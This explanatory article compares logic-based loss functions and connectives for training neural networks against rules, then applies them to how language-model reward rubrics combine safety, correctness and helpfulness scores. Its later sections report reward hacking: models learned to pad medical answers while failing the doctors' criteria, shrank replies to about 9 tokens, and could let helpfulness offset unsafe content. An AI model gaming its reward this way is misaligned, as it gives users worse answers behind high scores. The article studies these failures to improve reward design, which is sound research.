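The name comes from Jean-Yves Girard's linear logic of 1987, which treats assumptions as resources that a proof cannot freely copy or discard. Linear logic has two kinds of "and". In the quantitative version, one is the soft "and" and the other is addition, a + b. With addition, the rule "if a and b, then c" has the same penalty as "if a, then if b then c", because c − (a + b) = (c − b) − a. But addition also lets a well-satisfied condition offset a violated one. For example, penalties of −5 and 1 add up to −4. DL2 avoids this because its penalties are never negative. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues avoid it by training with the soft "and", whose penalty is never lower than that of the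 worst condition. A companion paper, *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026), develops a proof system in which proofs have numerical values, instead of just being valid or invalid.

### Where the scale ends

A fuzzy truth degree cannot rise above 1, and a DL2 penalty cannot fall below 0. Once a rule reaches that limit, its gradient is zero. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues argue that this hampers a common training method, which searches for a small change to an input that would break the rule and then trains on the changed input. The search follows the gradient of the rule loss uphill, so it needs a nonzero gradient even while the rule holds.

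Suppose a classifier's score for the correct digit must stay at or above 0.7, and a gradient-based search looks for a changed image that violates this constraint. The score is 0.8 on the original image and would fall by 0.02 with each step in the right direction. The DL2 penalty, max(0.7 − score, 0), is 0 for the first five steps, so the search has no gradient to follow from the original image. The unbounded loss, 0.7 − score, starts at −0.1 and rises with every step, so its gradient leads the search to a violation on the sixth.

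The argument is strongest for DL2 and the R-implications, which are flat over whole regions. Product connectives with a logarithmic loss still give a small gradient, because a sigmoid output never reaches 1. In the only experiment that tested the scale without "and" or "or", the unbounded scale did better than DL2. For rules that contain connectives, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues could not separate the effect of the scale from that of the formulas.

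A drawback of an unbounded scale is that a satisfied rule never stops influencing training. One way to put the refusal rule on this scale is to give each truth degree x the loss −log(x/(1 − x)), which is 0 at x = 0.5. With d = 0.7 and r = 0.4, the losses are −0.85 and 0.41, and the rule's loss is the difference, 0.41 − (−0.85) ≈ 1.25. If r rises to 0.9, the rule's loss falls to −1.35. The rule now holds, but training can keep lowering its loss without limit by raising r or lowering d.

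The R-implications also count the rule as satisfied once r reaches d, but their gradient is then zero, whereas the gradient of b − a keeps pushing the danger estimate down. This difference did not matter for the image classifiers that Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues trained, because each rule's condition was the image's correct label, which training cannot change. It would matter for a danger estimate that the network learns.

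### Which laws a proof assistant has confirmed

Affeldt and colleagues compared most of these logics in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They also included the Yager family of t-norms, which equals Łukasiewicz at one setting of its parameter and approaches Gödel as the parameter grows. The table gives their results, except for the idempotence of the signal temporal logic measure at finite ν, which comes from Varnai and Dimarogonas. A proof system is sound if it derives only formulas that hold in the logic.

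| Logic | Idempotent "and" | Associative "and" | Shadow-lifting | "Not not p" equals p | Sound proof system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Łukasiewicz | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yager | No | Yes | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Product | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| DL2 | No | Yes | Yes | Has no "not" | Yes |
| Signal temporal logic, finite ν | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
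| Signal temporal logic, infinite ν | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

When ν is infinite, the "and" of signal temporal logic becomes the minimum, which restores associativity but removes shadow-lifting. Affeldt and colleagues consider product and DL2 the most promising logics for anyone who wants shadow-lifting, a sound proof system and the standard algebraic laws. One of those laws is residuation, which ties "if-then" to "and": "x and y" is at most z exactly when y is at most "if x then z".

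For DL2, this verdict applies to an extended version, to which Affeldt and colleagues added its own implication and the minimum and maximum as further connectives. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues assess the original version and list it as having neither an implication nor good algebraic properties.

For product logic, the verdict applies to the Goguen implication and the native negation, which makes "not 0.5" equal to 0 and "not not 0.5" equal to 1. Machine-learning systems more often use the Reichenbach implication and define negation as 1 − x. With this pair, double negation cancels but residuation fails. Residuation requires "x and y" to be at most z whenever y is at most "if x then z". For example, when x = 0.5, y = 0.6 and z = 0.25, "if x then z" is 0.625, so y meets the condition, but "x and y" is 0.3, which is more than z.

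The formal proofs also uncovered mistakes in earlier work. Some formulas for comparing numbers in fuzzy logic gave results outside the range from 0 to 1. The original proof that the signal temporal logic measure is shadow-lifting covered only one of the measure's two formulas, and Affeldt and colleagues supplied the missing case.

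## Which connectives have worked best in experiments?

Product connectives have most often performed best when researchers used rules to improve a network's accuracy with few labels, but no ranking holds across all the comparisons. In one comparison, Łukasiewicz connectives reached 97% accuracy on a task where product and Gödel connectives reached 20%. When researchers used formal proof to check whether image classifiers obeyed their rules, training with any of the three sets of connectives was hardly better than training without rules.

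### Digits with few labels

In an early comparison from 2020, van Krieken and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with labels for only 1% of the images. The network also learned a second predicate, about pairs of images. In the first task, this predicate was "the two images show the same digit", and a typical rule was "if both images show a 0, they show the same digit". In the second task, it was "the two digits sum to 9". One rule was that every digit has a partner with which it sums to 9, and another listed the ten possible pairs.

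The table gives the accuracy on test digits when every part of the rules used the same set of connectives. The Yager t-norm equals the Łukasiewicz t-norm at p = 1 and approaches the Gödel t-norm as p grows.

| Connectives used throughout | Same digit | Sum to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Gödel with Kleene-Dienes | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Gödel with its R-implication | 95.0% | Not tested |
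| Product with Reichenbach | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| Product with Goguen | 94.8% | Not tested |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| Yager, p = 2 (S-implication) | 77.7% | 95.2% |
| Yager, p = 20 (S-implication) | 95.6% | 95.5% |

Product with Reichenbach was the only one of the three standard sets that clearly helped. Accuracy without rules varied by about 0.2 points between runs, so the Gödel and Łukasiewicz results are hard to distinguish from training without rules. On the second task, the gradient from the Łukasiewicz rules was zero throughout training, so the network learned only from the labels.

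However, the product runs were set up differently from the others. They used the logarithm of the product for "for all", while the other sets of connectives used their own aggregators, and they gave the rules ten times as much weight. The gains were also modest by the standards of the time. The best result in the study, with both sets of rules and a mixture of connectives, was 98.0%. Ladder Networks, a method that learns from unlabelled images without any rules, had already reached 98.9% with only 100 labels.

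Van Krieken and colleagues also measured how much of the training signal pointed the right way. For Łukasiewicz on the first task, they write that 1% of the push on consequents was correct, and they attribute the poor result to this. But their table lists 86% for consequents and 12% for antecedents. The 1% can't be right if the 12% is, because every rule in the task is true of the real digits, so in each case the consequent is true or the antecedent is false. Łukasiewicz pushes equally hard on both, so the two correct shares should add up to at least 100%, and the table's figures nearly do. In several other runs with the Łukasiewicz implication, however, the correct share for consequents was between 3% and 7%, so their explanation may still hold for those.

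### Changing one connective at a time

The same researchers then mixed connectives from different sets. They started from a combination that had done well in early trials: the logarithm of the product for "for all", a generalised mean for "there exists", a Yager t-norm for "and" with the matching "or", and the sigmoidal Reichenbach implication. Then they replaced one part at a time.

| Part replaced | Task | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
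|---|---|---|---|---|
| "For all" | Same digit | 86.6% | 96.3% (logarithm) | 78.2% |
| "There exists" | Sum to 9 | 95.3% | 96.1% | 95.9% |
| "And" and "or" | Sum to 9 | 20.4% | 20.3% | 97.0% |
| S-implication | Same digit | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| R-implication | Same digit | 90.5% | 93.6% | 96.0% |

For "for all", the generalised mean of the errors with p = 2 scored 96.2%, almost as good as the logarithm of the product. For "there exists", a generalised mean with p = 1.5 scored 96.9%, beating all three standard formulas. Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that the choice of aggregator matters more than any other.

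The Łukasiewicz formula was the worst choice for "for all" and the best for "and". Its flat region does much less harm when the formula combines two inputs than when it combines the thousands of pairs in a training batch.

The collapse of product and Gödel to 20% is harder to explain. Van Krieken and colleagues observe that in those runs a larger share of the gradient went to consequents (0.46 and 0.47, against 0.31 for Łukasiewicz). But the Yager run with p = 20 had a share of 0.66 and still reached 94.9%.

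Another possibility is that the networks stopped using most of the labels. A network that uses only the labels 4 and 5, and recognises those two digits correctly, has an accuracy of about 20%. This would raise its score under the generalised mean. If one image in ten is a suitable partner for a given digit, "there exists a partner" scores only 0.1^(1/1.5), or 0.22. If the network sorts all the images into 4s and 5s, half of them are suitable partners, and the score rises to 0.63. The product "there exists" is fully true with just one suitable partner, so having more would not raise its score, and the product set did reach 96.1% on this task when it supplied every connective.

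This doesn't explain why Yager with p = 20 avoided the problem, since its two-input "and" and "or" never differ from Gödel's by more than 0.04. In some of these runs, a small change may have been enough to alter the result. Without repeated runs, the 77-point gap isn't enough to judge product connectives in general.

### When the labels use the same logic

Medina Grespan and colleagues (2021) treated labels such as "this image is a 3" as logical statements and used each set of connectives to score them along with the rules. Only the product connectives, with a logarithm, turn the labels into the usual cross-entropy loss.

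In the first experiment, one classifier learned digits from labels. Two others had to give the last digit of the sum and of the product of two digits, and they learned only from rules such as "if the first image is a 3 and the second a 4, the sum is 7". The second experiment used text chunking, which divides sentences into noun phrases, verb phrases and so on. Its rules forbade impossible sequences, such as a word that continues a verb phrase right after one that starts a noun phrase. The chunking figures are F1 scores for models trained on a tenth of the training data.

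| Connectives | Digits, 1,000 labels | Sums and products, 1,000 labels | Sums and products, 25,000 labels | Chunking, no rules | Chunking, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel with Kleene-Dienes | 95.0% | 87.3% | 91.5% | 70.3 | 70.8 |
| Product with Reichenbach | 95.1% | 76.9% | 90.1% | 79.5 | 79.7 |
| Product with Goguen | 96.3% | 88.0% | 91.8% | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 95.8% | 75.9% | 82.3% | 76.5 | 76.8 |

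Product with Goguen did best in every column, but not in every setting tested. With 5,000 labels, Gödel was slightly ahead on sums and products, at 91.1% against 90.8%.

The chunking results provide little evidence about rules. Without any rules, product scored 9 points higher than Gödel, and adding rules raised each score by less than a point. The experiment mostly measured the advantage of cross-entropy as a loss for labelled examples.

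Two of the competitors were also modified from the standard versions. Training with Gödel connectives alone was unstable and gave low accuracy, so Medina Grespan and colleagues first trained those networks with product and Goguen connectives, then switched to Gödel. The Łukasiewicz conjunction gave an untrained network almost no gradient, so they replaced it with a plain sum of the truth degrees. The table therefore overstates how well the standard versions of both work.

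Goguen's success is surprising because van Krieken and colleagues found it worse than using no rules. The difference may depend on which part of the rules needed training. Here, labels taught the network the antecedents (the digits), and only the rules trained the consequents (the sums and products). Goguen mainly trains the consequent, as this task required, while Reichenbach can also reduce its loss by making the digit classifier less confident. The gap between the two fits this explanation, since it shrank from 11 points with 1,000 labels to under 2 points with 25,000, which constrained the digit classifier more.

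Medina Grespan and colleagues got better results than all four with a simpler method. They trained the digit classifier first, used its predictions to label the sums and products, and then trained the other two classifiers on those labels. With 1,000 digit labels and the product loss, this gave 89.7% on sums and products, compared with 88.0% for the best joint training. The method works only because the two digits determine their sum and product, and few rules have this property.

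### Rules about small changes to an image

Flinkow and colleagues instead wanted an image classifier to obey a rule for every slightly altered version of an image as well as for the original. Their first comparison, in 2023, applied the rules only to training images, which rarely broke them. For the version published in March 2025, they trained on altered copies that broke the rule as badly as possible. They found these copies with Auto-PGD, a gradient-based search that adjusts its own step size, and balanced the two losses with GradNorm.

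They report three figures for each network: its accuracy, the share of images for which the rule still holds after a random change, and the share for which it still holds after an attack, meaning a fresh search with twice as many steps. They give one set of figures per logic, without a spread, taken from the point near the end of training where accuracy times the attack figure was highest.

The first rule required that no output probability change by more than 0.1. It contains no "and", "or" or "if-then", so DL2 and fuzzy logic differ on it only in how they score an inequality. Obeying the rule lowered accuracy considerably.

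| Training | Handwritten digits: accuracy | Handwritten digits: survives attack | Clothing images: accuracy | Clothing images: survives attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 99.2% | 0.02% | 89.8% | 0.02% |
| DL2 | 93.0% | 80.8% | 79.2% | 58.1% |
| Fuzzy logic | 91.0% | 93.5% | 75.2% | 86.9% |

The second rule tested "and" and "or" on traffic signs. For each group of related signs, such as speed limits, the network had to assign a total probability of at most 2% or at least 98%. Attack survival rose from 63.6% without the rule to 94.2% with Łukasiewicz, 93.6% with Gödel, 92.8% with product and 88.6% with DL2, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Product and DL2, the two with shadow-lifting, had the lowest survival rates of the four, although in theory they should have done better.

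Two more experiments tested the "if-then" connective. One used rules about even and odd digits, and the other used rules about similar classes in the CIFAR-10 photographs, such as "if the score for 'cat' is at least 0.1, 'dog' must score at least as high as 'frog'".

| Logic | Even and odd: survives attack | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: survives attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 25.2% | 62.8% | 37.0% |
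| DL2 | 72.4% | 65.5% | 61.7% |
| Gödel R-implication | 89.5% | 58.9% | 86.1% |
| Goguen | 48.3% | 52.5% | 79.7% |
| Kleene-Dienes | 77.6% | 13.9% | 21.8% |
| Łukasiewicz | 99.9% | 18.7% | 97.1% |
| Reichenbach | 99.9% | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Sigmoidal Reichenbach | 99.7% | 16.1% | 9.5% |

Flinkow and colleagues judged Reichenbach the only one of these implications that follows both modus ponens and modus tollens. On the photographs, it reduced accuracy to 13%, where guessing would give 10%. The network had learned to keep the score for "cat" low even for pictures of cats, so the rule no longer applied. The Gödel R-implication never pushes an antecedent down, and it kept most of the accuracy. By Flinkow and colleagues' own criterion, accuracy times attack survival, it scored 0.51 and Goguen scored 0.42, although they mark Goguen as the best logic in this experiment.

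In the even-and-odd experiment, accuracy stayed near 91% under Reichenbach and Łukasiewicz, but the networks gave most of the probability to even digits on images of odd digits too. The rule was that if the even digits have a total probability of at least 0.6, then the even digits other than the correct one must have at least three times the total of the odd digits, and the same with "even" and "odd" swapped. Under both logics, the half about even digits applied to every image and the half about odd digits to none. The reported percentages imply this, although the text describes it the other way round.

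A network can satisfy the rule and predict every digit correctly without learning anything useful about odd and even numbers. Suppose that, for an image of a 7, it assigns 0.25 to "7" and 0.15 to each of the five even digits. It still predicts 7. The odd digits total 0.25, so their half of the rule does not apply, and the even digits total 0.75, exactly three times as much, which satisfies the rule.

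Flinkow and colleagues conclude that strong derivatives matter more than shadow-lifting, consistency or the two patterns of inference. They doubt that any single logic can be best for every rule, data set and network, and suggest asking which kinds of rule need which properties.

### Surviving an attack and passing a proof

A failed attack doesn't prove that a rule holds, because a better attack might succeed. Verified satisfaction is stricter because it requires a proof that the rule holds for every permitted change to an image. A program called Marabou searches for that proof or a counterexample, but it can run out of time before finding either.

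In the 2025 study, Flinkow and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to check whether the raw score for the correct digit stayed at 3 or above, testing 500 digit images with a limit of 30 seconds each. Networks trained with DL2 and with fuzzy logic both satisfied this rule under attack on 100% of images. For changes as large as those used in training, Marabou proved the rule for 73 images and timed out on 144 with DL2, and proved it for 27 and timed out on 207 with fuzzy logic. The published rates of 20.5% and 9.2% exclude timeouts; as shares of all 500 images, they are 14.6% and 5.4%. When the permitted change was half as large, the published rates were about 93% for both.

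In May 2026, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues used verification as the main test. They trained small networks five times per logic and scaled the rule loss automatically, without tuning each logic separately. The table gives the results for the rule that the correct digit must keep the highest score when each pixel changes by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any spread shown is the standard deviation over the five runs.

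| Logic | Survives random change | Survives attack with own loss | Survives attack with Quantitative Linear Logic | Verified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 94.0% | Not applicable | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gödel | 95.3% | 94.7 ± 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.6% | 92.3 ± 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Product | 95.3% | 94.3 ± 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| DL2 | 84.5% | 70.4 ± 34.0% | 23.1% | 10.4 ± 21.6% | 26.4 ± 32.8% |
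| Signal temporal logic | 85.0% | 68.5 ± 34.9% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 4.0 ± 6.2% |
| Quantitative Linear Logic | 95.9% | 67.7 ± 4.0% | 67.8% | 46.0 ± 23.2% | 30.0 ± 28.8% |

The three fuzzy logics look best when their networks are attacked using their own losses, but Marabou could not prove that these networks obey the rule on any image. Timeouts don't explain this, since Marabou reached a decision on more than 99% of images. The first two columns show that the fuzzy-logic attacks broke the rule hardly more often than random noise did. Fuzzy losses are flat wherever the rule holds, so the search had no gradient to follow. An attack built on Quantitative Linear Logic, which keeps a gradient there, broke the same networks on more than 99% of images.

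The same kind of search also supplied the altered images for training. The fuzzy-logic networks therefore probably trained on images little more challenging than random noise, and they may have failed more because of the search than because of the connectives. Training them on images found with the Quantitative Linear Logic loss would separate the two causes, but the comparison didn't include such a run.

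The 46% for Quantitative Linear Logic is uncertain because it varied a lot between runs and Marabou timed out on almost a third of the images. The attack broke the rule on about 32% of images, so the true rate is probably between 46% and 68%. DL2's spread between runs is twice its average of 10.4%, which suggests that one of the five runs produced nearly all of that average. Quantitative Linear Logic also lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points, while the fuzzy logics barely lowered it.

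The other experiments gave more mixed results. One used photographs of dice, with 272 images for training and 68 for testing. For each pair of opposite faces, the network had to predict exactly one as visible. Marabou verified this for 6.2% of images when the network was trained without a rule, 5.9% with Łukasiewicz, 3.4% with product and 2.9% with Gödel. Quantitative Linear Logic reached 14.7%, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points. One test image is about 1.5 percentage points, so the fuzzy logics trailed the network trained without a rule by about two images at most.

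A weaker rule for the dice required only that the network never predict two opposite faces together. Gödel and Łukasiewicz gave the same average accuracy, verified share and timeouts as training without a rule, which suggests that the rule gave those networks no training signal. Product verified 12.9%, a negligible difference from the 12.4% verified without a rule. With softer settings, signal temporal logic and Quantitative Linear Logic both verified more than 80%. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues write that Quantitative Linear Logic consistently did better than any other logic, but on this rule signal temporal logic was slightly ahead when both used the setting 5, at 73.5% against 69.7%.

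The two logics tied exactly on a rule that the score for the correct class must stay above a threshold. The rule is a single comparison with no connectives, so both logics compute the same loss. On handwritten digits, both verified 93.4% of images and timed out on the rest, while DL2 verified 24.2%. On clothing images, both verified 99.0%, while DL2 verified 15.2%. DL2 differs here only in cutting the penalty off at zero, so this is the clearest evidence that the scale matters apart from the connectives.

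With Quantitative Linear Logic at its softest setting, a rule that kept clothing and footwear apart was verified on 97.4% of images, compared with 31.0% for DL2 and at most 28.4% for signal temporal logic. Training without the rule gave 19.0%. The experiment did not include the fuzzy logics.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues read their results as support for shadow-lifting. But shadow-lifting alone was not enough, because the product t-norm has that property and training with it still produced no verified results on the digits. The researchers also acknowledge that their small networks and simple rules do not represent real applications.

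### Why the rankings conflict

Much of the product connectives' early lead came from their aggregator, the operator used for "for all". In a follow-up experiment, van Krieken and colleagues gave every set of connectives the same aggregator but kept each set's own "and", "or" and "if-then".

| "For all" | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each set's usual aggregator | 95.3% | 96.5% | 94.9% |
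| Generalised mean of the errors, p = 2 | 96.3% | 96.7% | 96.6% |
| Logarithm of the product | 96.2% | 97.0% | 96.9% |

The gap between the best and worst sets shrank from 1.6 points to 0.4 or 0.8. Some of the improvement may come from the optimiser, since the follow-up used gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam.

The optimiser can also change the ranking. Under Adam, Reichenbach beat the Łukasiewicz implication by 96.3% to 96.0%, and sigmoidal Reichenbach was no better than the ordinary version. Under plain gradient descent, Łukasiewicz beat Reichenbach by 97.0% to 96.9%, and sigmoidal Reichenbach beat both with 97.3%. Goguen and the Gödel R-implication came last under both optimisers. Gödel connectives may need a different optimiser. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) describes how training with them can stall in shallow local minima, which the Gödel Trick counters by adding noise to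 each parameter. None of the four main comparisons used this method, so their results may understate how well Gödel connectives can perform.

The same connectives can also rank differently depending on whether the weight of the rule loss is fixed or set automatically. Van Krieken and colleagues used two fixed values, Medina Grespan and colleagues tuned the weight on held-out data, and Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues rescaled the rule's gradient to half the length of the task's gradient. Rescaling removes one of product's main weaknesses, the small gradient when several parts of a conjunction are low, but it can't help Łukasiewicz where the gradient is exactly zero.

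Longer rules tend to hurt Gödel and Łukasiewicz most. *Time to Reason* (2026) tested rules about sequences of events, in which "always" becomes an "and" over every time step and "eventually" becomes an "or". Product did best. Gödel got worse and more erratic as the formulas grew, because each training step under Gödel sends a signal to only one observation. Product was also ahead in Takemura and Inoue's digit-sum experiments.

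Product can still go wrong when a formula repeats a predicate. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) found that product was generally the best of the fuzzy options, but exact probabilities were better still. On one version of a task that involved adding handwritten numbers, product failed to find the best solution in two of ten runs. The vanishing gradients of Gödel and Łukasiewicz mattered much less when the rule was only a term in the loss, because the network still learned directly from its own predictions.

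The choice of rules can matter as much as the choice of connectives. With the connectives fixed, van Krieken and colleagues got 97.3% in the same-digit task using all three kinds of rule together, but only 95.2% to 95.8% using any one kind alone. The best single kind was "if x is the same digit as y, then y is the same digit as x", which does not mention any particular digit.

The connectives that work best for training may not work best for scoring. *T-Norm Operators for EU AI Act Compliance Classification* (2026) used the Łukasiewicz, product and Gödel t-norms to classify 1,035 cases under 14 formalised rules, without training. Łukasiewicz and product led to significantly different decisions, and Gödel traded precision against recall in borderline cases. The main objection to using Łukasiewicz in training is that it has regions with no gradient, which does not matter here.

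## What does the choice mean for rules about how a language model should behave?

Developers who train chatbots write a list of conditions, such as "the reply is safe" and "the reply is correct", have a second language model score each one, and combine the scores into a single number. The formula that combines the scores acts as a connective, even though developers rarely set out to choose a t-norm. Under some common formulas, a good score on one condition can make up for a bad score on another.

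### From conditions to a training signal

The language model that does the scoring is called a judge. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used calculation. The judge reads a prompt, a reply and one condition, and a program subtracts the log-probability of the answer "No" from that of "Yes". A sigmoid turns the difference into a truth degree, so 0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes 0.88.

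Training can use the combined score in two ways. If the truth degrees come from the trained model's own output probabilities, gradient descent can differentiate through the formula, and the connective's derivatives matter as they do for a classifier. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a prompt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. No derivative passes through the formula. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives each reply an advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

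advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Adding a constant to every score in the group, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, does not change the advantages. The plain average of n conditions therefore gives the same advantages as their sum minus n − 1, which is the Łukasiewicz "and" without its cut-off at 0.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind at OpenAI. A grader model estimated the probability of propositions such as "the reply contains a short apology" and "the reply is judgmental". The program multiplied the relevant probabilities to estimate how likely a reply was to belong to a class such as "ideal refusal". It then added a weighted sum of these numbers to an ordinary helpfulness score. The system used a product within each class and a sum overall, so a high enough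 helpfulness score could offset the penalty for breaking a safety rule.

In a human evaluation, 97.3% of this model's replies were free of unsafe content, and it answered 97.0% of the requests it should have answered. A model trained on human safety ratings scored 100% and 84.7% on the same two measures. In a smaller model with hand-set weights, multiplying those weights by ten raised safety from 96.2% to 98.6% but cut the share of harmless requests answered from 90.3% to 87.7%. (The appendix table seems to have the column headings for safety and requests answered swapped, so these figures follow the text.) Mu and colleagues did not compare the product with another "and".

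### Common formulas and the connectives they resemble

Later systems use longer lists of conditions, called rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) either takes a weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts or has the judge read the whole rubric and return one score. The second method has no visible connective. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that helpfulness can outweigh safety in a sum. One of its alternatives subtracts a penalty when safety falls below a threshold τ.

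| Formula | Closest connective | Can one condition offset another? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum or average | Łukasiewicz "and" without the cut-off | Yes, at a fixed rate |
| Product or geometric mean | Product "and" | Yes, unless a score is 0 |
| Minimum | Gödel "and" | No |
| Average, but 0 if safety fails | "And" between a yes-or-no gate and an average | Not if safety fails, otherwise yes |
| Helpfulness − λ·max(0, τ − safety) | DL2's penalty for "safety is at least τ" | Yes, but below τ each point of safety costs λ points of helpfulness |

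*C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to improve molecules, uses the geometric mean as a smooth approximation of the minimum. The approximation is loose because the geometric mean ranks replies in the same order as the product.

### Four replies to one prompt

Suppose a model writes four replies to a prompt, and judges score each for being safe, correct and polite:

- A scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6.
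- B scores 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9.
- C scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6.
- D scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4.

The table gives each reply's combined score, with its GRPO advantage in brackets. The gate returns 0 if safety is below 0.5 and the average otherwise.

| Formula | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 (0.27) | 0.70 (1.09) | 0.60 (0.27) | 0.37 (−1.63) |
| Average, safety counted twice | 0.68 (0.94) | 0.60 (0.37) | 0.60 (0.37) | 0.33 (−1.69) |
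| Minimum | 0.3 (−0.33) | 0.3 (−0.33) | 0.6 (1.67) | 0.2 (−1.00) |
| Product | 0.162 (−0.04) | 0.243 (1.00) | 0.216 (0.65) | 0.040 (−1.61) |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 (−0.58) | 0.1 (1.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Safety gate | 0.6 (1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 0.6 (1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |

B is probably unsafe, but it wins under the average, the product and Łukasiewicz. If safety counts twice, the winner is A, which is safe but probably wrong. Only the minimum picks C, the reply with no bad score. With τ = 0.5 and helpfulness equal to the average of the other two scores, the penalty formula puts C ahead of B only if λ exceeds 1.5.

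The two kinds of training also affect B differently. Under the product connective, reinforcement learning makes all of B more likely, including whatever made it unsafe. If training could differentiate through the formula instead, the derivatives for B would be 0.81 for safety and 0.27 for each of the other conditions, so training would mainly make B safer.

In the Łukasiewicz row, A, C and D tie at 0, so a group without B would provide no signal, which is the reinforcement-learning version of a vanishing gradient. With B in the group, its score of 0.1 earns the same advantage that a score of 1 would. Even a change that preserves the ranking can change what training encourages. For example, taking the logarithm of the product moves A's advantage from −0.04 to 0.24, so training would encourage A slightly instead of discouraging it.

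Gates can produce ties too. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to 0 if any essential condition scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential conditions score between 0.5 and 1. If safety and correctness are both essential, all four replies tie at 0.

If the judges return only yes or no, with a cut-off at 0.5, only C meets every condition, so it wins under every t-norm and under the average. The choice of t-norm then makes no difference, but the choice between an "and" and a sum can still matter.

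### The refusal rule within a group

Replies in a group answer the same prompt, so they share a danger estimate d. The Reichenbach score, 1 − d + d·r, rises with the refusal value r at a rate of d, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels that rate. Suppose one reply has r = 0.9 and three have r = 0.1. If the refusal rule is the only reward, the reply with r = 0.9 gets an advantage of 1.73 whether d is 0.95 or 0.05.

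Kleene-Dienes and Łukasiewicz give the same advantages as Reichenbach at d = 0.95. At d = 0.05 each scores all four replies equally, so neither encourages the model to refuse a harmless request. GRPO therefore removes Reichenbach's usual strength with a frozen detector, which is that its push is proportional to the danger. Adding the rule's score to a helpfulness score before standardising restores this proportionality, since d then determines how much the rule counts relative to helpfulness.

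### Offsetting in practice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests what happens when a model can make up for doing badly on one condition by doing well on another. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions, keeping the optimiser fixed and changing how the reward combined the criteria. A language-model judge then scored the replies for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is how well the replies met detailed criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness is how well they met criteria written by doctors and never used in training.

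| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower limit on length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in "and" groups, then summed | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten "and" groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| All criteria in one rewritten group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

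Under the weighted sum, the model learned to write long answers that mentioned many relevant things. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. Edits to the untrained model's answers show why. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. With "and" groups, naming an item lowered the score by 0.3.

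When the conditions in a group are independent, improving one helps in proportion to the chance that all the others hold, as with the product "and". This scaling is a weakness in a differentiable loss, but here it removes most of the reward for isolated, easy additions.

The "and" groups recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and no reinforcement-learning reward in the table restored the untrained model's level. A single overall score and a version that gave partial credit within each group both did as well as the rewritten groups. The evidence against scoring every criterion separately and adding the scores is therefore stronger than the evidence for a strict "and". With the single large group, all the replies in about two thirds of the sampled groups received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them.

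The results also depended on the subject. For science questions, combining the original criteria differently recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5. For writing tasks, the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

A plain sum also ignores how the value of meeting one condition can depend on meeting another. A clear explanation of a dose has little value if the reply recommends the wrong drug. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents such dependencies as a graph and uses the graph to adjust the criteria's probabilities before adding them up.

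### Why a strict "and" can fail too

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained models on mathematics problems with two yes-or-no rewards. The first was for a correct answer. The second was for using fewer than 200 tokens (pieces of text) in one test, and for giving a negative number as the answer in another. Only about 5% of the problems had a negative correct answer, so the reward for negative numbers mostly conflicted with correctness.

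The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. "Solved" is the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct.

| Reward | Solved, brevity test | Mean length in tokens | Correct and brief | Solved, negative-answer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% | 63.4% |
| Average of the two | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% | 4.1% |
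| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 other | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% | 61.6% |
| Minimum | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% | 5.1% |
| Gate on correctness | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% | 63.2% |

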